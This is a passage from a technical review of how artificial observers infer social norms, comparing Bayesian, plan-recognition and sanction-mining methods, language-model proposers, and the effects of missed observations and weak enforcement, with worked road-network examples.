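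When the robot ignored the norm in no more than about 25% of runs, the most probable expression that the search found was the true norm or an equivalent one. Above that level, "no norm" sometimes scored higher than the true norm, but no other expression ever did. We would expect this because the prior gives "no norm" a much higher probability than a detailed two-part rule. The 25% limit should therefore rise if the observer sees more runs, because the evidence accumulates while the prior stays the same.

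The researchers also scored the behaviour of an observer that adopted whichever norm the walks visited most often. The table gives some of the results.

| Share of runs that ignore the norm | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.920 | 0.974 |
| 10% | 0.977 | 0.977 |
| 25% | 0.839 | 0.939 |
| 35% | 0.773 | 0.878 |
| 55% | 0.816 | 0.938 |

These scores may be high partly because the norm applies only after a red block has gone into zone 1. If one of the five blocks is red, a robot that knows no norms and chooses zones at random would break the norm in at most 18% of runs, giving a precision of at least 0.82 and a recall of 1. If two are red, the precision would be at least 0.64. Without knowing this baseline, it is hard to tell how much the observer learned when the robot often ignored the norm.

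The random walks also failed to converge. The researchers measured this with $\hat{R}$, a statistic that compares the variation between walks with the variation within each one. It should fall towards 1 as the walks get longer and settle on the same distribution, but its average rose from 1.05 to 1.24 as the researchers increased the length from 50 steps to 1,200. This may be because a walk that has found a good norm seldom accepts the worse norms between that norm and another good one.

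The share of time the walks spend at each norm is therefore an unreliable estimate of its probability. Cranefield and Dhiman point out that an observer who only wants the best norm can ignore these shares, score every norm the walks visit, and adopt the one with the highest score. They still call for a more efficient search. Their grammar allows only one obligation or prohibition at a time, with at most one exception, so it does not solve the problem of combining norms.

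### Language models that propose norms

Someone still has to write the grammar, but a language model can propose norms in ordinary language without one. Recent studies have measured how well this works.

In NormGym, the model states its belief about the norm and its confidence at every step. Li and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol finished 44.0% of its errands without a violation when it had to work out the norm, and 90.7% when they told it the norm. The model can mostly follow these norms, so its main difficulty is finding them. The stronger models' beliefs improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then levelled off, even though the models kept breaking norms and receiving sanctions.

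Training helped only a little. Li and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. Before training, it never finished an errand without a violation. It finished 3.9% of errands without a violation after it was trained to pick the right norm from a list of candidates, and 13.7% after it was trained both to act lawfully and to judge other agents' actions.

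In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could learn 48 invented norms for writing messages, such as replacing "because" with "brimble". A newcomer agent answered difficult exam questions and could discuss them with two other agents, which gave it no useful reply unless its message followed the norm. A newcomer that only had a record of past discussions largely failed to learn the norms, even when it ran on a frontier model. It did much better when a separate module edited its messages to fit the norm, though the results varied widely between models and types of norm.

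The modules often proposed norms with too many parts. When the other agents had harmless personal habits, the modules copied these along with the norm. In one case, the norm required a single symbol, but the module's description added a second symbol and the words "side" and "velmish". When the researchers limited messages to 200 words and gave the other agents long-winded habits, such as writing a sonnet before answering, the strongest module model, Gemma 4 31B, lost over half of its accuracy on the questions and over half of its success in following norms.

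A Bayesian observer can guard against this mistake with a prior that favours shorter rules, as Cranefield and Dhiman's prior does. When an agent without a given habit still receives a reply, the observer would also count that as an unpunished violation of the supposed rule.

Several recent systems combine the two approaches by using a language model to propose hypotheses and Bayes' rule to weigh them. None infers social norms, but the same design could. *Playing ZendoWorld* (2026) describes an agent that tries to discover a hidden rule about arrangements of blocks. A language model suggests five rules for each of seven kinds of feature, such as colour or stacking, and translates each rule into a program. The agent checks the programs against labelled examples and keeps a set of 25 hypotheses, including copies of those that fit best.

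*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) applies the idea to other agents' behaviour. Its system, ROTE, has a language model write programs that might explain what an agent does, then reweights them by how well they predict the agent's actions. In *Language and Experience* (2025), a learner tries to work out the rules of a game. A game with only five objects can have more than $10^{20}$ possible sets of rules. The learner keeps 20 candidate sets and modifies them step by step, much as Cranefield and Dhiman's search does. A language model guides the changes, so a message such as "yellow kills you" makes the corresponding rule more likely to be proposed.

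In the 2021 search, the prior drops out of $r$ because the proposals come from the prior. If a language model makes the proposals instead, $r$ has to include a correction for how often the model proposes each norm. Otherwise norms gain probability simply because the model proposes them more often. Even with the correction, a norm the model never proposes cannot gain any probability, whereas the grammar can eventually generate every norm in its language.

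### Language models that propose plans

Language models can also help with the plan library. One option is to have no library and let the model recognise goals directly, but this becomes harder as plans get longer. In tests by Gusmão and colleagues where GPT-5.4 saw every action, it found the true goal in 96% of problems in a delivery domain, where plans had about 22 actions. It found the true goal in 54% of problems in the dock-worker domain, which had almost the same number of possible goals but much longer plans.

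Another option is to search a library more efficiently. In *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Meneguzzi, Buchweitz and colleagues (2026) had nine language models write heuristics, rules of thumb that guide a planner towards a solution. On seven standard domains, a setup they had chosen in advance solved more problems than either of two existing general-purpose heuristics. Such heuristics make it quicker to find one plan for a goal, but they would be less useful to an observer who needs every alternative plan.

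A language model can also fill gaps in the library. In *Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning* (2025), a planner asks ChatGPT for help whenever it has no method for a task, then generalises the answer into a reusable method. Learning methods this way consistently reduced the number of calls to ChatGPT on ten random problems in each of two domains, package delivery and search and rescue.

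An observer who built a library this way would have to check that the society's members really have the methods. Suppose a language model adds a ferry from H to M that doesn't exist. None of the ten travellers takes it, and with four plans in the library, each trip multiplies the odds of a ban on the ferry by 1.33, raising them from 0.5 to about 8.7. This mistake does the observer no harm, since there is no ferry to take. But if the ferry exists and the travellers have never heard of it, the observer will infer the same ban and give up a lawful route.

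## Moves, violations and sanctions that nobody sees

Even an observer with the right plan library and the right candidate norms may have an incomplete record of what people did. It may see a traveller leave H and arrive at M but not see which road they took. It may watch a traveller cross the bridge and see nobody object. Or somebody may cross the bridge while the observer is elsewhere, so the observer never records the violation.

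Unobserved moves do the most harm to plan-based methods. An observer who expects punishment is misled when it sees a violation but no sanction, and hidden violations distort its estimate of how well people obey the norms.

### Reconstructing a route from a few sightings

Lazzarin also used his simulated network of law-abiding drivers to test the effect of missing moves. The network had 35 roads, of which 30 were always open and five were prohibited. His near-perfect results came from an observer who recorded each driver's position after every move. He then repeated the experiment with an observer who recorded it only after every two, three or four moves. This observer still saw where each trip began and ended, and knew how many moves the driver had made, including the missed ones.

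To fill the gaps, Lazzarin adapted the symbolic plan recogniser that Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka describe in *Fast and Complete Symbolic Plan Recognition*. The recogniser returns every plan that fits the observations, without ranking them by probability. It stores the plan library as a tree and marks its steps with time tags.

The researchers illustrate this with a robot footballer. At time 1, the observer sees the player take up a position, a step that appears in four places in the library: twice under defending, once under attacking and once under scoring. The recogniser tags a step with the current time only if one of three conditions holds:

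- the player was already on that step at the previous time,
- the step follows one that has the previous time's tag, or
- the step is the first in its plan, since a player can drop one plan and start another.

The larger plan that contains the step must also pass this test. At time 1, two of the four places fail it. One comes after other defensive moves that the observer has not seen, and the other is part of scoring, which must come after attacking.

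At time 2 the player turns, which fits defending, attacking and scoring. At time 3 the player kicks, and only scoring includes a kick. Scoring has to follow attacking, so the recogniser can also infer that the player was attacking at time 1, and it rules out defending.

Lazzarin used routes instead of football plans. His tree starts at the junction where a driver sets out, and each further level contains the junctions the driver could have reached with one more move. In his example, a driver leaves junction 0, and the observer records a position after every two moves. After two moves the driver is at junction 5, which gets tag 1 on the second level. After four moves the driver is at junction 4, which appears twice on the fourth level, at the end of the routes 0, 1, 5, 9, 4 and 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. Only the first route contains a junction with tag 1, so the recogniser rejects the second.

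Sometimes several routes pass this test. Lazzarin's observer then chose one of them at random.

| Observer records a position | Prohibited roads correctly found, out of 5 | Most common result |
|---|---|---|
| after every move | nearly 5 | all 5 found |
| after every 2 moves | about 3.7 on average | not stated |
| after every 3 moves | about 1.4 on average | 2 found, 3 wrongly cleared |
| after every 4 moves | 0 or 1 in most tests | none found, 5 wrongly cleared |

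When the observer gets one sighting every three moves, Lazzarin reports 3.75 mistakes per test, or 11% of all roads. This fits the other figures, because an observer that finds 1.4 prohibited roads misses about 3.6, so very few of the mistakes are lawful roads wrongly flagged as prohibited.

### How one wrong guess clears a prohibited road

Lazzarin explains the decline with the example of a driver who wants to go from junction 9 to junction 11 when the road from 9 to 13 is prohibited. The driver goes through junction 10. An observer that sees only the start and end of the trip cannot tell this route from the one through 13, so it picks one at random. If it picks the route through 13, it adds the prohibited road to its list of roads that are certainly allowed, and it never removes a road from that list.

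Observing more trips doesn't fix this problem. Suppose that on the road map the observer sees travellers only at H and M, and guesses at random which of the three roads they took. Each lawful trip has a 1 in 3 chance of being mistaken for a bridge crossing, which would rule out the true prohibition. The probability that the prohibition survives nine lawful trips is only $(2/3)^9 \approx 0.026$.

Lazzarin's observer wrongly flagged few lawful roads throughout, but this is probably a side effect of the same fault, since random guesses also clear lawful roads that drivers never use. With a sighting after every four moves, the typical observer ended up believing that it could use every road.

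Lazzarin suggests ranking the possible routes by probability instead of choosing at random. This would help, but not enough as long as clearing is permanent. Even if a better recogniser mistook only one lawful trip in twenty for a trip over the bridge, there would be a probability of over 99% that the observer had cleared the bridge after a hundred trips.

A more reliable fix is to use all the routes that fit the sightings. The observer would clear a road only if it lies on all of them, and suspect a road only if it lies on none. The driver's real route is always among those that fit, so the driver must have used any road that lies on all of them. As long as nobody breaks a norm, the observer would therefore never clear a prohibited road by mistake. But it would learn more slowly, and it would learn nothing from travellers it sees only at H and M. Lazzarin did not test this rule, although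 his recogniser already produces the list of routes this rule needs.

Counting evidence does not solve the problem if the observer keeps guessing. With random guesses, nine lawful trips would give the bridge about six counts in favour of a prohibition and three against. The other two roads would get the same counts, so the observer could not detect the norm from them.

The Bayesian observer would also go wrong if it guessed the moves it did not see. Three wrong guesses in nine lawful trips would lower the odds of never(B) from 0.5 to about 0.000006. It can instead add up the probabilities of all the plans that fit what it saw. Under that rule, a trip seen only at H and M leaves the odds unchanged. Cranefield and colleagues did not include this case. They let the observer see only part of a trip but assume that part has no gaps.

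Missing moves affect data mining differently. If the observer hears a shout but missed the traveller's arrival at the bridge, the method can only attribute the shout to something innocent, such as setting out from H. If the observer hears ten shouts, all about the bridge, and has a 10% chance of missing each arrival, the probability of seeing the arrivals before all ten shouts is only 35%. A threshold of 100% would therefore usually reject the true norm.

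The observers in the 2010 simulation by Savarimuthu and colleagues could end up at that setting. They started with a threshold of 50% and raised it five points at a time while the norms stayed the same. If they found no norm, they lowered the threshold by the same steps. An observer that missed moves would therefore lose a norm and later recover it, whereas Lazzarin's observer never recovers one.

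Plan recognisers can cope with missing information. In a follow-up to *Fast and Complete Symbolic Plan Recognition* with the same main title, Avrahami-Zilberbrand, Kaminka and Zarosim distinguish between losing one feature of an observation, such as a player's speed, and losing the whole observation. For a lost feature, they add a "missing" branch to the decision tree that matches observations with plans. The branch keeps every plan that was still possible, so the recogniser returns a longer list of plans instead of failing.

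Goal recognition has also moved towards incomplete records, and Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi (2019) describe it as a task that often starts from partial observations. But a norm identifier needs more than the goal. An observer who sees a traveller at H and M knows where the traveller went but still needs to know which road they took, and a better goal recogniser cannot supply that.

### A rival that learned from violations

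Lazzarin compared his plan-based observer with one modelled on the data-mining method, which learned from violations. In this version, drivers ignored the prohibitions on half of their trips, though many of those trips were lawful anyway. Whenever a driver used a prohibited road, the observer received a signal, but not the driver's name.

The observer collected the last two moves of all three drivers, so each signal led it to suspect up to six roads, usually because of a single offence. It then dropped any road that accounted for at least 1/35 of all recorded moves. A window of one move had worked badly because the observer sometimes reacted late and missed the offence.

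This observer found fewer prohibited roads than the plan-based observer did with a full view. It flagged almost 30% of all roads and made nearly 11 mistakes per test. These two figures must be approximate, because 30% of 35 roads is ten or eleven, so nearly 11 mistakes would leave almost no correctly flagged roads.

Lazzarin then let the pruning threshold vary. The program lowered it whenever the list had seven or more roads and raised it whenever the list had fewer than two. This gave the observer a rough idea of how many prohibitions there were, which Lazzarin admits it should not have. The list got shorter, but the observer missed more prohibited roads than it found.

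Lazzarin concludes that plan recognition is the better choice, while acknowledging that the two observers worked under different assumptions. Each observer had the conditions it needs. The plan-based observer watched drivers who never broke a rule, while the rival watched drivers who often ignored the rules and whose every violation produced a signal. The rival also had a full record of the moves, so the experiment doesn't show how missing moves would affect it. Lazzarin also left out the step in which the observer asks a neighbour to confirm each suspicion.

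Counting mistakes also favours an observer that marks very few roads as prohibited. One that declared every road open would make five mistakes, fewer than half as many as the rival, without having learned anything. With sightings after every four moves, the plan-based observer came close to doing this. A newcomer who relied on it would drive down prohibited roads. Relying on the rival would help them avoid some of those roads, but they would take many needless detours.

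### Violations that nobody punishes

Suppose the observer, with a perfect view of the bridge, sees a traveller cross it and hears no shout. There may be no norm against crossing, or there may be one that nobody bothered to enforce.

Data mining yields nothing from such a trip, and after a long period without sanctions it drops a norm it had already found. This happened in the simulations of Savarimuthu and colleagues when the agents who punished littering moved to another area. Agents who kept a record of the norms from each area did better when they came back, because they could immediately ask whether an old norm still held. On average, about 80% of them identified the norm, compared with about 50% of agents without a record.

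Deleting the norm is correct if a norm needs somebody to enforce it, because nobody in the park punishes violations any more. But Oren and Meneguzzi set out to find norms that people obey without visible punishment, so for them the norm would still exist. Their algorithms ignore reactions, so a trip over the bridge counts as evidence against the prohibition whether or not somebody shouts in response.

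The Bayesian method does use silence. With the near-certain enforcement of the 2016 experiments, a silent violation multiplied the odds of the norm by 0.02. Now suppose that members of the society notice only half of all violations and punish only a fifth of those they notice. Only one violation in ten then draws a sanction. With stray punishments still at 1% of steps, a violation without a signal multiplies the odds by

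$\dfrac{(1-0.01)(1-0.5 \times 0.2)}{1-0.01} = 0.9$

and a violation with a signal multiplies them by

$\dfrac{0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.5 \times 0.2}{0.01} = 10.9.$

Weak enforcement therefore makes silence almost useless as evidence and a shout about nine times less informative. Under stronger enforcement it took almost ten lawful trips to offset the silence, but now one is more than enough. The table gives the odds of never(B) after the ten trips, starting from 0.5.

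| Compliance rate | Nobody shouts, reliable enforcement | Nobody shouts, weak enforcement | Shout, reliable enforcement | Shout, weak enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.004 | 0.17 | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.03 | 1.3 | 139 | 15 |

When enforcement is weak and the compliance rate is 0.99, an observer who sees somebody cross the bridge and hears nobody shout still thinks the norm is unlikely, but almost entirely because of the crossing rather than the silence.

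The observer has to supply the enforcement rate, and a wrong value can do more harm than a small sample. Suppose the bridge is forbidden, the compliance rate is 0.7 and enforcement is weak. In a typical hundred trips, ten travellers cross the bridge and one gets shouted at. An observer that knows the enforcement rate ends up with odds of about 6.7 million to 1 in favour of the norm. One that is right about everything else but assumes the reliable enforcement of the 2016 experiments ends up with odds of about 13 million to 1 against it, because it treats each of the nine unpunished violations as strong evidence that no norm forbids crossing.

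Watching longer does not reduce this error. With these enforcement rates, the observer still finds the norm when the compliance rate is above about 0.8, because the evidence from lawful trips outweighs the missing sanctions it misreads. At lower compliance rates, each additional trip makes the observer more certain, on average, that there is no norm.

Underestimating how reliably people punish violations is also harmful, because it can lead the observer to infer norms that don't exist. Suppose again that nobody has forbidden the slow bridge and about one traveller in 21 uses it. An observer who wrongly thinks that all three roads are equally attractive sees 95 trips that avoid the bridge and five that cross it, with no reaction from anyone. If the observer correctly believes that people here reliably punish violations, the five unpunished crossings bring the odds of a prohibition down to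 about 0.006, at a compliance rate of 0.99. If it wrongly believes that enforcement is weak, it discounts the lack of punishment and gets odds of over a million to 1 in favour of a prohibition.

An observer that doesn't know the enforcement rate can consider several possible rates. In the example with a hundred trips, if it initially considered reliable and weak enforcement equally likely, it would reach odds of about 3.3 million to 1 in favour of the true norm, half as high as if it had known the rate. It does not need to estimate separately how often people notice violations and how often they punish those they notice, because only the product of the two affects the odds.

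### Violations out of the observer's sight

The 2016 model includes a probability that members of the society fail to notice a violation, but it has no term for violations that the observer misses. Whether this omission matters depends on why the observer misses them.

An observer that misses whole trips at random loses lawful and unlawful trips in the same proportion, so it learns more slowly but has no reason to reach a different conclusion. Missing a trip can even help. An observer that missed the tenth trip would have seen nine lawful trips, giving odds of 18.7 in favour of never(B), compared with 0.19 after all ten. Algorithm 1 would also keep the prohibition, but the data-mining observer would lose its only evidence, the shout.

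The problem is harder if travellers break the norm mainly when they think nobody is watching. Statisticians call this a selection effect, because what the observer sees depends on what it wants to measure. Suppose half of all trips take place by day, when the observer is present and everyone obeys the norm. At night, 40% of travellers ignore it, and a third of those take the bridge. In 1,000 trips, about 67 travellers break the norm, but the observer sees 500 trips without a violation.

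The observer correctly concludes that the bridge is forbidden, and does so sooner than it would from a fair sample. However, it will think that compliance is close to perfect when the average rate is 0.8. If it then stays one night and sees a traveller on the bridge, it will lower its belief in the norm too much. Assuming a compliance rate of 0.99, it will divide the odds that the norm exists by 100, when at the true night-time rate of 0.6 it should divide them by only 2.5.

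The daytime record also fits two rules, "keep off the bridge" and "don't let anyone see you on the bridge". A newcomer who follows the first will stay out of trouble under either. But to predict what other people will do, for example whether they will stay off the bridge at night, the newcomer needs to know which rule they follow.

The selection effect harms data mining most. If people break the rule only when they are alone, nobody sees them or shouts at them, so the observer has no sanctions to learn from. The same behaviour helps the plan-based methods, because almost all the observed plans follow the rule.

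These points about how the methods would behave are arguments, not experimental results. Savarimuthu and colleagues mention, as possible designs, a selfish agent that may ignore a norm when no enforcer is present and opportunistic agents that may break it in certain situations, but their paper does not cover the component that makes such decisions. Lazzarin's drivers and the simulated agents of Cranefield and colleagues chose their routes without regard to who could see them, so those experiments do not test the effect. Oren and Meneguzzi assume that agents are unaware of the observer, which rules out the effect only in part, since travellers may also hide from their neighbours.

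A blind spot can mislead an observer even when nobody is hiding anything. Suppose there is no norm and twelve people travel from H to M, four by each road, but the observer cannot see the bridge. If it keeps only the trips it has seen from start to finish, it records four trips through the centre, four by the east road and none over the bridge. The Bayesian observer would then have odds of about 12.5 to 1 in favour of a ban on the bridge, and Algorithm 1 would also list the bridge as prohibited, in both cases only because the bridge was out of sight.

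The observer can use the discarded trips to correct the error. Four people left H and arrived at M without passing through the centre or along the east road, so they must have crossed the bridge. An observer that knows which places it can see and counts departures and arrivals can therefore estimate how many people use a road it never watches. If a norm did exist, the same count could be used to estimate how many people break it in secret. The method fails if there are two hidden roads, because the observer cannot tell how many of the missing travellers took each one.
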